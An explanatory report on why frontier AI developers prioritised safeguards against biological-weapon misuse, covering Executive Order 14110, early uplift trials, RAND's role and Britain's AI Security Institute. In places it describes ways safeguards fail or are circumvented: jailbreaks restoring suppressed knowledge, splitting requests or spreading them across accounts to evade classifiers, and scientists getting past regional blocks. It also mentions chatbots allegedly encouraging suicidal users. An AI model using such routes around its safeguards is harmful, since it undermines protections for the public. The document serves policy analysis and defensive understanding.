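# Government national-security demand and frontier AI developers' investment in biological safeguards

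## Biological safeguards and three explanations for their priority

Biological safeguards are measures that keep an AI model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made them some of their strictest protections against misuse. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic called it "striking—but not necessarily intuitive" that every frontier lab's safety framework refers to biological risk. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, write code and summarise contracts as readily as they explain virology, and Anthropic granted that a sceptic could name plenty of other security threats to put first.

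The nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven name biological weapons or a wider category that includes them. The exception is Cohere, whose framework focuses on its business customers and lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Ten frameworks name cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's mention of malware counts. A mention in a framework is therefore weak evidence of priority, and any explanation of biology's priority should account for where companies applied their strongest protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated extra safeguards aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and made biology a major early focus.

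Governments were asking about biological weapons in the same years that developers were prioritizing biological safeguards. Government interest may have influenced the developers' choice, or both groups may have been looking at the same danger or listening to the same people.

### Misuse, uplift and the CBRN group

Biological misuse of a chatbot means using it for advice on a weapons project. People looking for weapons information moved from printed manuals to the internet, and Anthropic expects them to ask AI models next. Much of the advice online is contradictory or wrong, and a web page can't help a reader work out why a procedure failed. A capable model could sort good information from bad, troubleshoot, and pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down.

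None of this produces a weapon by itself, because someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, similarly states that AI-generated biological designs have only theoretical value until someone synthesises and tests them.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial, as Anthropic did in its planning trials with Claude. One group gets the internet, another gets the internet plus a model, and specialists grade the results. The difference between the groups' grades is then an estimate of what the model contributed. That estimate depends on the baseline. Anthropic's trials use basic internet access, whereas OpenAI's framework uses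 the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline captures the total uplift across successive models. If the baseline instead moves forward with the technology, each new model may add only a little to what its predecessors already offered, and a long series of small increases could pass without alarm.

Developers also have to decide whose abilities they are worried about. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its upper threshold concerns moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

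Governments often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the initials CBRN. All four can cause mass casualties or lasting contamination, and the same agencies tend to organise the specialised detection, protective equipment and decontamination needed to respond to them. Information helps more with making some of these weapons than others. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which states guard closely, so advice from a chatbot doesn't remove the main obstacle. Anthropic argued that the materials for biological weapons have become easier to obtain as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and standard laboratory equipment gets easier to buy. A virus can also spread far beyond its first target.

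### How the safeguards work

Developers can intervene at several points between a model's training and its response to a user. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the main techniques and how each can fail.

Data filtering removes hazardous documents from the training text before the model can learn from them. But much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccine research, and a model can sometimes infer what is missing from the harmless material that remains. Refusal training comes later. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the training) or further training can bring that knowledge back out.

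A classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. A user who gets past the main model's training still has to get past the classifier. Users can try to evade it by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. A strict classifier will also block some legitimate scientists. Account monitoring partly addresses splitting by looking for suspicious patterns over time, but it somewhat reduces users' privacy. Vetted access instead opens restricted capabilities to people whose identity or purpose the developer has checked.

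In July 2025 every member of the Forum mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of prompts and answers in its framework, but the Forum still classed identity checks as experimental. By October 2026 Anthropic was citing "trusted access programs" in its IPO prospectus, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The Congressional Research Service recounts a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described working scientists circumventing its biological safeguards, including blocks on certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

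Synthesis screening is another barrier, outside the AI companies, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who the customers are. It can stop a dangerous design from becoming physical material, whether or not an AI model contributed to it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers that make these checks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

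### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and promises stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model reaches a specified level. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

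METR introduced the idea of a safety framework for frontier AI in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to produce frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released theirs, and all three covered biological weapons, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. The Seoul agreement therefore cannot explain why the earliest frameworks covered biological weapons, though requests from governments in 2023 might.

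It is unclear how much these frameworks bind the developers that wrote them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that its members' frameworks listed general techniques without specifying which suit biological risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54% on this assessment, triple the median.

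### Three explanations

According to the government-demand explanation, which gives officials the largest role, developers invested in biological safeguards because officials asked them to, through orders, requests, testing agreements, contracts or funding. In the United States, this demand would have had to work mostly without compulsion, because Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI. The explanation could still hold, because a company that expects regulation or wants government customers has good reason to behave well in ways officials will notice. Governments had treaties, agencies and budgets for countering biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so officials can easily recognise the risk as theirs to deal with. They can also easily recognise a safeguard against it as responsible conduct.

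A simpler explanation may be that developers and governments separately reached the same priority through assessed risk, a judgement, based on stated evidence, of how likely and how severe a harm is. Anthropic explains its own choice this way. It classes AI-assisted biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and bases the priority on the severity of the harm and on falling material barriers. The explanation is weakest on probability, because if the harm is large enough, even a very uncertain estimate of its likelihood can justify a safeguard, and the same argument would support protections against other catastrophes.

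The agreement between companies and officials may instead have had a common source. Biosecurity specialists and the philanthropies that fund them talk to both and may have persuaded them. Anthropic, for example, consults biodefence experts on what to evaluate, uses a virology test that SecureBio designed, and is co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The experts may well be right about the danger. This explanation differs from assessed risk in implying that another danger, with equally good evidence but no organised advocates, would have received less attention.

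All three could be true in part. They lead to different expectations about the record:

| | Government demand | Assessed risk | Shared experts and funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | An official request comes first and the safeguard follows. | New evidence comes first, and developers act on it whether or not a government has asked. | Expert warnings and grants come before both the request and the safeguard. |
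| Domains where demand and evidence differ | Safeguards go where officials ask, even on thin evidence. | Safeguards go where the evidence of serious harm is strongest, even if no official asks. | Safeguards go where specialists have organised and found money. |
| Demand falls or moves | New biological work slows, and effort shifts to whatever officials ask about next. | Biological work continues until the evidence changes. | Biological work continues while the same advisers and funders keep their influence. |
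| Reasons developers give | Orders, agreements, national security and government partners. | Severity and test results, with safeguards that change when the results do. | The same studies and threat descriptions that officials cite. |

A safeguard that predates a government request may still be a response to government demand, because developers can anticipate requests. Developers can also influence what governments demand. In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed policy for governments that would require frontier developers to test for and mitigate catastrophic risks in four categories, one of which is biological weapons. If a government later adopts a similar policy, that demand will have originated with a company.

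A developer that only wanted to satisfy officials might spread its effort over all four kinds of CBRN weapon, so Anthropic's concentration on biology counts somewhat against the crudest version of the demand explanation. Weaker safeguards against harms to individual users would fit that explanation, because those harms have little to do with national security even when there are named victims. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people in the period before their suicides. A defender of the assessed-risk explanation could answer that a pandemic would kill vastly more people.

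When government demand moves away from biology, companies may keep their old safeguards because removing a classifier they have already built gains them little goodwill and saves them little trouble. New trials and new safeguards are therefore better evidence of whether investment follows demand.

The reasons given in Anthropic's 2025 essay fit every column of the table. The essay argues from severity, acknowledges outside experts, and credits pre-deployment testing (tests by a government body or other outsider before a model's public release) conducted with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies may also copy one another, so the first movers are better evidence of motive than the firms that followed. The frameworks of OpenAI, Magic and Microsoft all distinguish between a less skilled person who makes a known threat and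 an expert who makes a new one. Shared advisers could explain the resemblance, but so could a later company reading an earlier company's document.

### What counts as investment

Budgets would be the natural evidence for settling the question, but no frontier developer appears to publish its safety spending by risk domain. The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators, none of which is spending. When it asked how many technical staff work on each safety team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

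Outsiders have tried to estimate how much AI labs work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an AI model to sort the labs' publications by title into safety, capabilities and other. Neither method can separate work on biological safeguards from other safety work.

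Larger published figures don't isolate spending on biological safeguards either. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but this total is far too broad to show the cost of running a biological classifier. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, without giving a figure for biology.

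That leaves four things to observe: the thresholds that developers declare, the classifiers they deploy, the trials they pay for and the contributions they pledge. They don't deserve equal weight. A threshold takes little effort to write. A classifier uses computing power, slows answers and turns away some paying biologists, so a developer that runs one gives something up, whatever its motive. A trial costs money and may show no uplift, which would weaken the case for the safeguard. A pledge comes with a figure, but the money may arrive late or cover several purposes.

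Developers seldom disclose what they spend on biological safeguards. One exception is the reward of up to $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's, but what it spends on salaries and computing for those safeguards remains private.

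## The 2023 White House briefings and Executive Order 14110

Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, began testing chatbots with questions about biological weapons in February 2023, eight months before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The work began after Anthropic approached the firm. Casagrande (2023) described it to a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions covering each stage of a weapons project and asked each one at least ten times, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

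Gryphon also worked with developers to measure how fast the models were improving. They tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande expected the next generation to make far fewer errors. He thought that a study in 2022 would probably have judged the risk low, and that one in 2024 might find models that could truly help an attacker. He based this forecast on a short trend in accuracy, which is different from uplift.

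Working with the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Gryphon made an early attempt to measure uplift. Several teams with similar training planned an attack on paper, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Casagrande reported that the teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the result preliminary because few teams took part, and acknowledged that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much chatbots help.

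### The box of test tubes

Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, also briefed officials at the White House in 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he brought a small black box of a dozen test tubes, which held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) places the meeting in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. The date is less certain, but *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it in the spring.

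Accounts differ on who obtained the recipe. Bloomberg Law and RAND both report that a chatbot gave it to Casagrande. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times investigation, Dance credits Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled materials into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The accounts are compatible if Esvelt prepared the box that Casagrande carried. In that case the recipe came from OpenAI's ChatGPT, although Anthropic had first engaged Casagrande's firm. Esvelt has consulted for both companies.

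The box showed that a chatbot could name the ingredients and that a buyer could get them. It showed much less about whether a novice could put them together, because experts had chosen the questions and could judge the answers. The demonstration also didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine. RAND's commentary treats it as a sign of how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to making such weapons, which goes well beyond what Casagrande told the Senate forum. The demonstration was plainly effective at getting officials' attention, because even those who couldn't evaluate a virology test could understand a box of test tubes.

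### From May to November 2023

In public, the White House started with broader worries. On 4 May it summoned the chief executives of the big technology companies, and AFP's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023) reported a planned discussion of how consumers could benefit from AI. Six days later O'Brien (2023), in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards*, listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that had agreed to let outsiders attack their models in a public exercise.

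On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks that included those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and they covered much else, including labels for AI-generated content and research on bias.

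Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July. He said that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts, which fits the February start that Casagrande gave for Gryphon's work. Amodei told the senators that current models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of the missing steps within two to three years. He said Anthropic had already added mitigations to its models and briefed government officials on its findings. He also recommended a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models, so Anthropic was presenting evidence of the risk and asking for government demand in the same testimony.

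Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. In London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI-made bioweapons could endanger millions of lives, and that many people call such weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks existential threats. To widen the discussion beyond catastrophe, she argued that "existential" also describes harms already happening, such as a wrongful imprisonment after a biased facial-recognition match. The next day she told reporters that disinformation was among the greatest threats to democracy.

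### Which models the order covered

The main reporting duties in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from the rest), and can be used in many contexts. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (its adjustable numbers). It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety.

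The definition gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and evading human control through deception. The sequence doesn't establish a ranking, because the words "such as" introduce the list and a model could meet the definition through any of the three. Section 2 is slightly better evidence of biology's standing, since it lists biotechnology first among AI's "most pressing security risks", ahead of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

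A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards against the dangerous use. A company therefore couldn't train its model to refuse weapons questions and then claim an exemption from reporting. This was sensible, because jailbreaks can defeat refusal training and anyone who steals the weights can remove it. But it also meant that adding a biological safeguard didn't reduce a company's legal obligations. The company could benefit from the safeguard only by describing it in its reports to the government, where officials might see it as a sign of good conduct.

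### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring developers to report their training plans and related security measures, who held the weights of finished models and how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. Companies had to describe their mitigations along with the red-teaming results.

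The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run in four areas. The first was biological weapons, and the others were finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list did not include chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biological item specifically concerned non-state actors, which is very close to what Gryphon had been testing for.

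The wording left a large gap because the White House asked only for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". Anthropic could comply by submitting work it had already commissioned, but a less careful company that had run no biological tests could also comply without reporting any, and might even have had a small incentive not to run them. The order did not require developers to refuse biological questions, run classifiers or delay releases.

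The White House relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct parts of industry for national defence. This may help explain why the reporting section focuses on weapons and cyberattacks. Without new AI legislation, an administration could connect those dangers to national defence much more easily than it could connect discrimination in hiring. Biological risks would then have been easier to address under existing law, as well as easy for politicians to understand, although the order doesn't give this as the reason for its choice.

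### The compute thresholds

Commerce needed to know which companies had to report, but the definition in Section 3(k) was hard to apply before anyone had tested a model. The White House therefore set temporary thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic or protein sequences.

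The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological threshold in 10²³ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40% of it, reaching the general threshold would take about 29 days and reaching the biological one about 42 minutes.

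The model sizes also differ greatly. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small unit of text or biological sequence. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with five billion parameters would reach 10²³ after about 3.3 trillion.

The order treated the two kinds of model differently because a chatbot gives a user information and advice, while a biological design tool, trained on sequences, can help a scientist design a new protein or other biological agent. These tools can also be far smaller than a frontier chatbot, so a single threshold high enough to exclude ordinary language models would have missed nearly all of them.

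The lower figure does not fit the definition well. A five-billion-parameter model trained only on protein sequences lacks the broad training data and tens of billions of parameters that Section 3(k) requires, yet the interim rule covered "any model" above the threshold. The order also leaves "primarily" undefined, so it is unclear how Commerce would have treated a model trained on an even mixture of scientific text and genetic sequences. The interim rule did not cover a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations, even if its developer had found that it gave good advice to people trying to make weapons.

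The lower threshold matters less to the history of chatbot safeguards than its place as the order's most explicitly biological number suggests. It was aimed at specialised sequence models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic's classifiers and refusal training protect general-purpose models, which were subject to the higher threshold.

### What agencies had to do

The order assigned most of its biological work to the government. Section 4.4 covers AI and CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and every instruction in it is for a federal official. The table below separates these duties from the ones imposed on companies. The deadlines are calculated from 30 October 2023.

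| Who had to act | What the order required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of covered models | Report training plans, weight security, red-team results and mitigations to the government | Commerce to impose the duty by 28 January 2024 |
| Owners of very large computing clusters | Report each cluster's existence, location and computing power | Commerce to impose the duty by 28 January 2024 |
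| Defense Department | Contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help produce CBRN weapons and report to the president | 27 April 2024 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Establish a synthesis-screening framework | 27 April 2024 |
| NIST | Write red-teaming guidelines and start work on benchmarks, including for biosecurity | 26 July 2024 |
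| Energy Department | Plan tools to evaluate biological, chemical, nuclear and other threats, and develop model guardrails | 26 July 2024 |
| Agencies that fund life-science research | Make screened suppliers a condition of funding | 180 days after the framework |

The Homeland Security report was the most directly relevant to developers. The White House told the department to identify which types of model might present CBRN risks and to recommend, but not impose, rules for training, releasing and using them, including safety evaluations and guardrails. The department was also told to consult private AI laboratories as appropriate, which would give the companies a chance to influence the government's view of the danger their own products posed.

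The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, had the wider assignment of assessing how AI could increase biosecurity risks, with attention to generative models trained on biological data. They also had to consider whether federal datasets on pathogens were safe to use for training, and how AI could reduce biological risk. The last topic reflected a trade-off absent from the companies' reporting duties, since restrictions on biological AI may also slow vaccine development and disease surveillance.

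Synthesis screening received the most detailed instructions. The White House science office had to set a framework with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking both orders and customers. NIST would work with industry on technical specifications, and Homeland Security would stress-test the screening and report on it every year. The order only set out to "encourage" DNA suppliers to screen, but it used research funding to give the framework force. Agencies were to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed it. The 2026 synthesis-screening policy takes the same approach.

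The order treated cyber risk more strictly than biological risk. The White House directed Commerce to propose regulations that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber use. The providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. The order had no similar requirement for users who asked a chatbot about pathogens. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the order, which the Trump administration revoked, as "calling for stronger biological safeguards". That fairly summarizes its purpose, but the binding parts required companies to disclose what they had done and left the safeguards up to them.

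### The dispute over who wrote it

In October 2023, before Biden signed the order, Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune, 2023). Critics feared that the fellows would steer policymakers towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies immediately.

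In December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on the order's requirements and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat recounted the findings a few days later. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior information scientists, Jeff Alstott, had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND. Politico described them as well-known effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many in the movement regard pandemics and advanced AI as leading threats to humanity.

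Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the story on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains both the reporting duties and the biological provisions. Cruz added that Alstott had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and that all six appeared in the order. He demanded a detailed account of RAND's role within two weeks.

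The match between Alstott's testimony and the policy is suggestive, but it could have several causes. The White House may have adopted his proposals, or he may have been recommending measures that officials already favoured. RAND and the White House were in contact at the time, so each could have influenced the other.

Cruz's larger accusation was that the order let the government decide what content Americans see, and that RAND had helped the administration censor social media. The order's text gives this limited support. Section 4.5 asks for standards on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, and the interim reporting list includes tools that "influence real or virtual events", a vague phrase that could worry a critic. But the reporting duties mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and model security, and none of the biological clauses deals with political speech.

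Cruz's claims about the connections between RAND and the AI companies were better supported, though some details were wrong or out of date. His Senate Commerce Committee letter describes Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can select some of the company's directors. VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz himself was, however, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

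RAND representatives acknowledged that the institute had advised the government but denied that this was improper. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies that was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, told VentureBeat that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do". He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order. He pointed out that the order's provisions on securing model weights had already appeared in the July commitments, months before his report on the subject. In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had responded to policymakers' requests. This doesn't contradict Politico's central claim, because RAND could have helped draft the order without its chief executive taking part.

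Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used new freedom-of-information records to show how Matheny, while at the White House in 2021 and 2022, hired Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Matheny had founded and that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it, under a law for such staff loans. The article links him most closely to the restriction of chip exports to China.

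Buchanan replied that he had scrupulously followed the law and ethics requirements, that he took direction only from Biden and his senior aides, and that presidents of both parties had hired AI experts in this way. The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The records document a network and a hiring route, but they don't show who drafted Section 4, and they provide no direct evidence of why it gave biology special attention.

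RAND appears to have helped with the text, probably more than its spokespeople liked to emphasise. There is no comparable evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic dictated any clause. The biological provisions could have come from RAND, from officials with long careers in biodefence, or from both. Much of the synthesis-screening section built on existing government guidance, as the order acknowledges.

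### Developers' part in creating the demand

The order cannot have prompted the early work on biological safeguards, which came before it. OpenAI had experts in biological risk probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. After the first round of red-teaming, Gryphon convened workshops for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify the kinds of misuse that Anthropic's models should learn not to assist. By July, Amodei was reporting mitigations in deployed models, and in September Anthropic published a safety framework that covered biological weapons among other dangers. These early measures were probably much weaker than the classifiers of 2025, and there is no public figure for what they cost.

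An earlier, private request from officials might have prompted the biological testing. Companies knew by the spring that the White House was watching them, and the voluntary commitment announced in July must have taken some weeks to negotiate. But Anthropic had approached Gryphon by February, before the chief executives' meeting in May and, as far as the available dates show, before the briefing with the test tubes. On the current record, expert concern and a company's own testing came before the official request.

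Anthropic and its advisers then helped to bring about that request. Amodei presented the company's findings directly to officials in testimony and briefings. Casagrande also reached officials, although nothing in the record indicates that Anthropic asked him to. Officials also adopted the vocabulary. In May 2024, Biden's homeland security adviser, Liz Sherwood-Randall, warned that chatbots might let many more people with less scientific training manipulate biology (*Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall*, 2024). Her concern about less-trained users matched both the order's definition and the question that Gryphon had been investigating for developers.

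The same experts also advised the government on carrying out the order. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan sent NIST recommendations for biosecurity red-teaming, rigorous evaluation before release, customer checks and specific guidelines for biological design tools. Esvelt both advised the government and consulted for developers. This doesn't make him wrong, but it means that agreement between a company's safety policy and a federal guideline is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have drawn on the same few people.

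Officials were also ready to listen, because Washington had dealt with dangerous instructions on a new medium before. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that in 1995, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein was trying to restrict the publication of bomb-making instructions because of what was appearing on the early internet. Officials already saw bioterrorism as the government's responsibility, so Anthropic only had to persuade them that chatbots were now relevant to it.

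The shared-experts explanation therefore fits 2023 best, at least for Anthropic. Government demand may have mattered more for companies that acted later. OpenAI published the first version of its own safety framework that December, seven weeks after the order. It had tested for biological risk well before then, so the timing could reflect government pressure, competition with Anthropic or a plan already under way.

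## Britain's AI Security Institute and its testing priorities

In 2023, the British government set up UK AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to test frontier models itself. At the time, the White House was asking companies to report their own tests. UK AISI can't order a developer to do anything, so any influence it has had on safeguards came through access, expertise and reputation.

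### The Downing Street meeting

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they began with polite talk about the British economy, then Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting recalled that he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known declaration of that kind, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, did not appear until 30 May, so Sunak may have heard about it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations.

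In a New York Times article that ran as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the executives telling him at the meeting that AI was accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He is the only participant quoted on the exchange, and he credits the companies with raising national security, while TIME's sources credit him with raising risk. Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported that day's joint statement, which said the participants discussed risks from disinformation and national security to existential threats but didn't say which side raised them. The two accounts could both be right if Sunak asked about risk and the executives mentioned national security in reply.

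No one mentions biological weapons in any of these accounts. But Anthropic had engaged Gryphon Scientific about three months earlier, so Amodei, at least, could have talked about biological testing.

### From a promise of access to an institute

Sunak persuaded all three executives to give a government taskforce access to their models before release. He had set up the taskforce a month earlier, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. In June he announced the agreement as "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what that meant. They asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and, TIME reports, privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They had concluded that it was better to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them.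 Because the taskforce depended on the companies' goodwill, it had some reason to prefer tests they considered legitimate, and they already accepted testing for biological risks.

Sunak made the taskforce permanent at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Ian Hogarth would stay on as chair, and the taskforce's advisory board, which included national-security figures as well as computer scientists, would advise the new institute. The summit also produced an agreement that developers would submit models for governments to test, according to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* from the think tank Institute for Government.

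The institute owes much of its standing to its funding. It started with £100 million, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. By May 2026, according to The Star, it had £360 million in government backing and roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute.

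### Biology's place among the priorities

At the launch, ministers promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. The institute's founding policy paper grouped AI's abilities in biology and chemistry with those in cybercrime and persuasion, since all of these could help both legitimate and malicious users. It had separate headings for effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control.

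The institute narrowed this down within a few months. In February 2024, as the AI Security Institute later recounted, it published a list of the tests it was developing and the risks it would measure. Its first technical results followed in May. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, and the summary in the institute's index of posts lists agent capabilities among the subjects tested, along with cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. The summary does not mention bias.

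In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would keep working on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and for biological testing that seems accurate. The institute's technical staff had already been concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks, so the new name mostly reflected what they were doing.

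The institute dropped bias from its remit when it was renamed, but it still studies some social questions. Later in 2025 it published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people, and it has also examined emotional reliance on AI. Biological misuse remained a priority through changes of governing party and remit, as one would expect if officials of any party see the risk as their responsibility. This history is also consistent with officials finding the evidence on biology more alarming.

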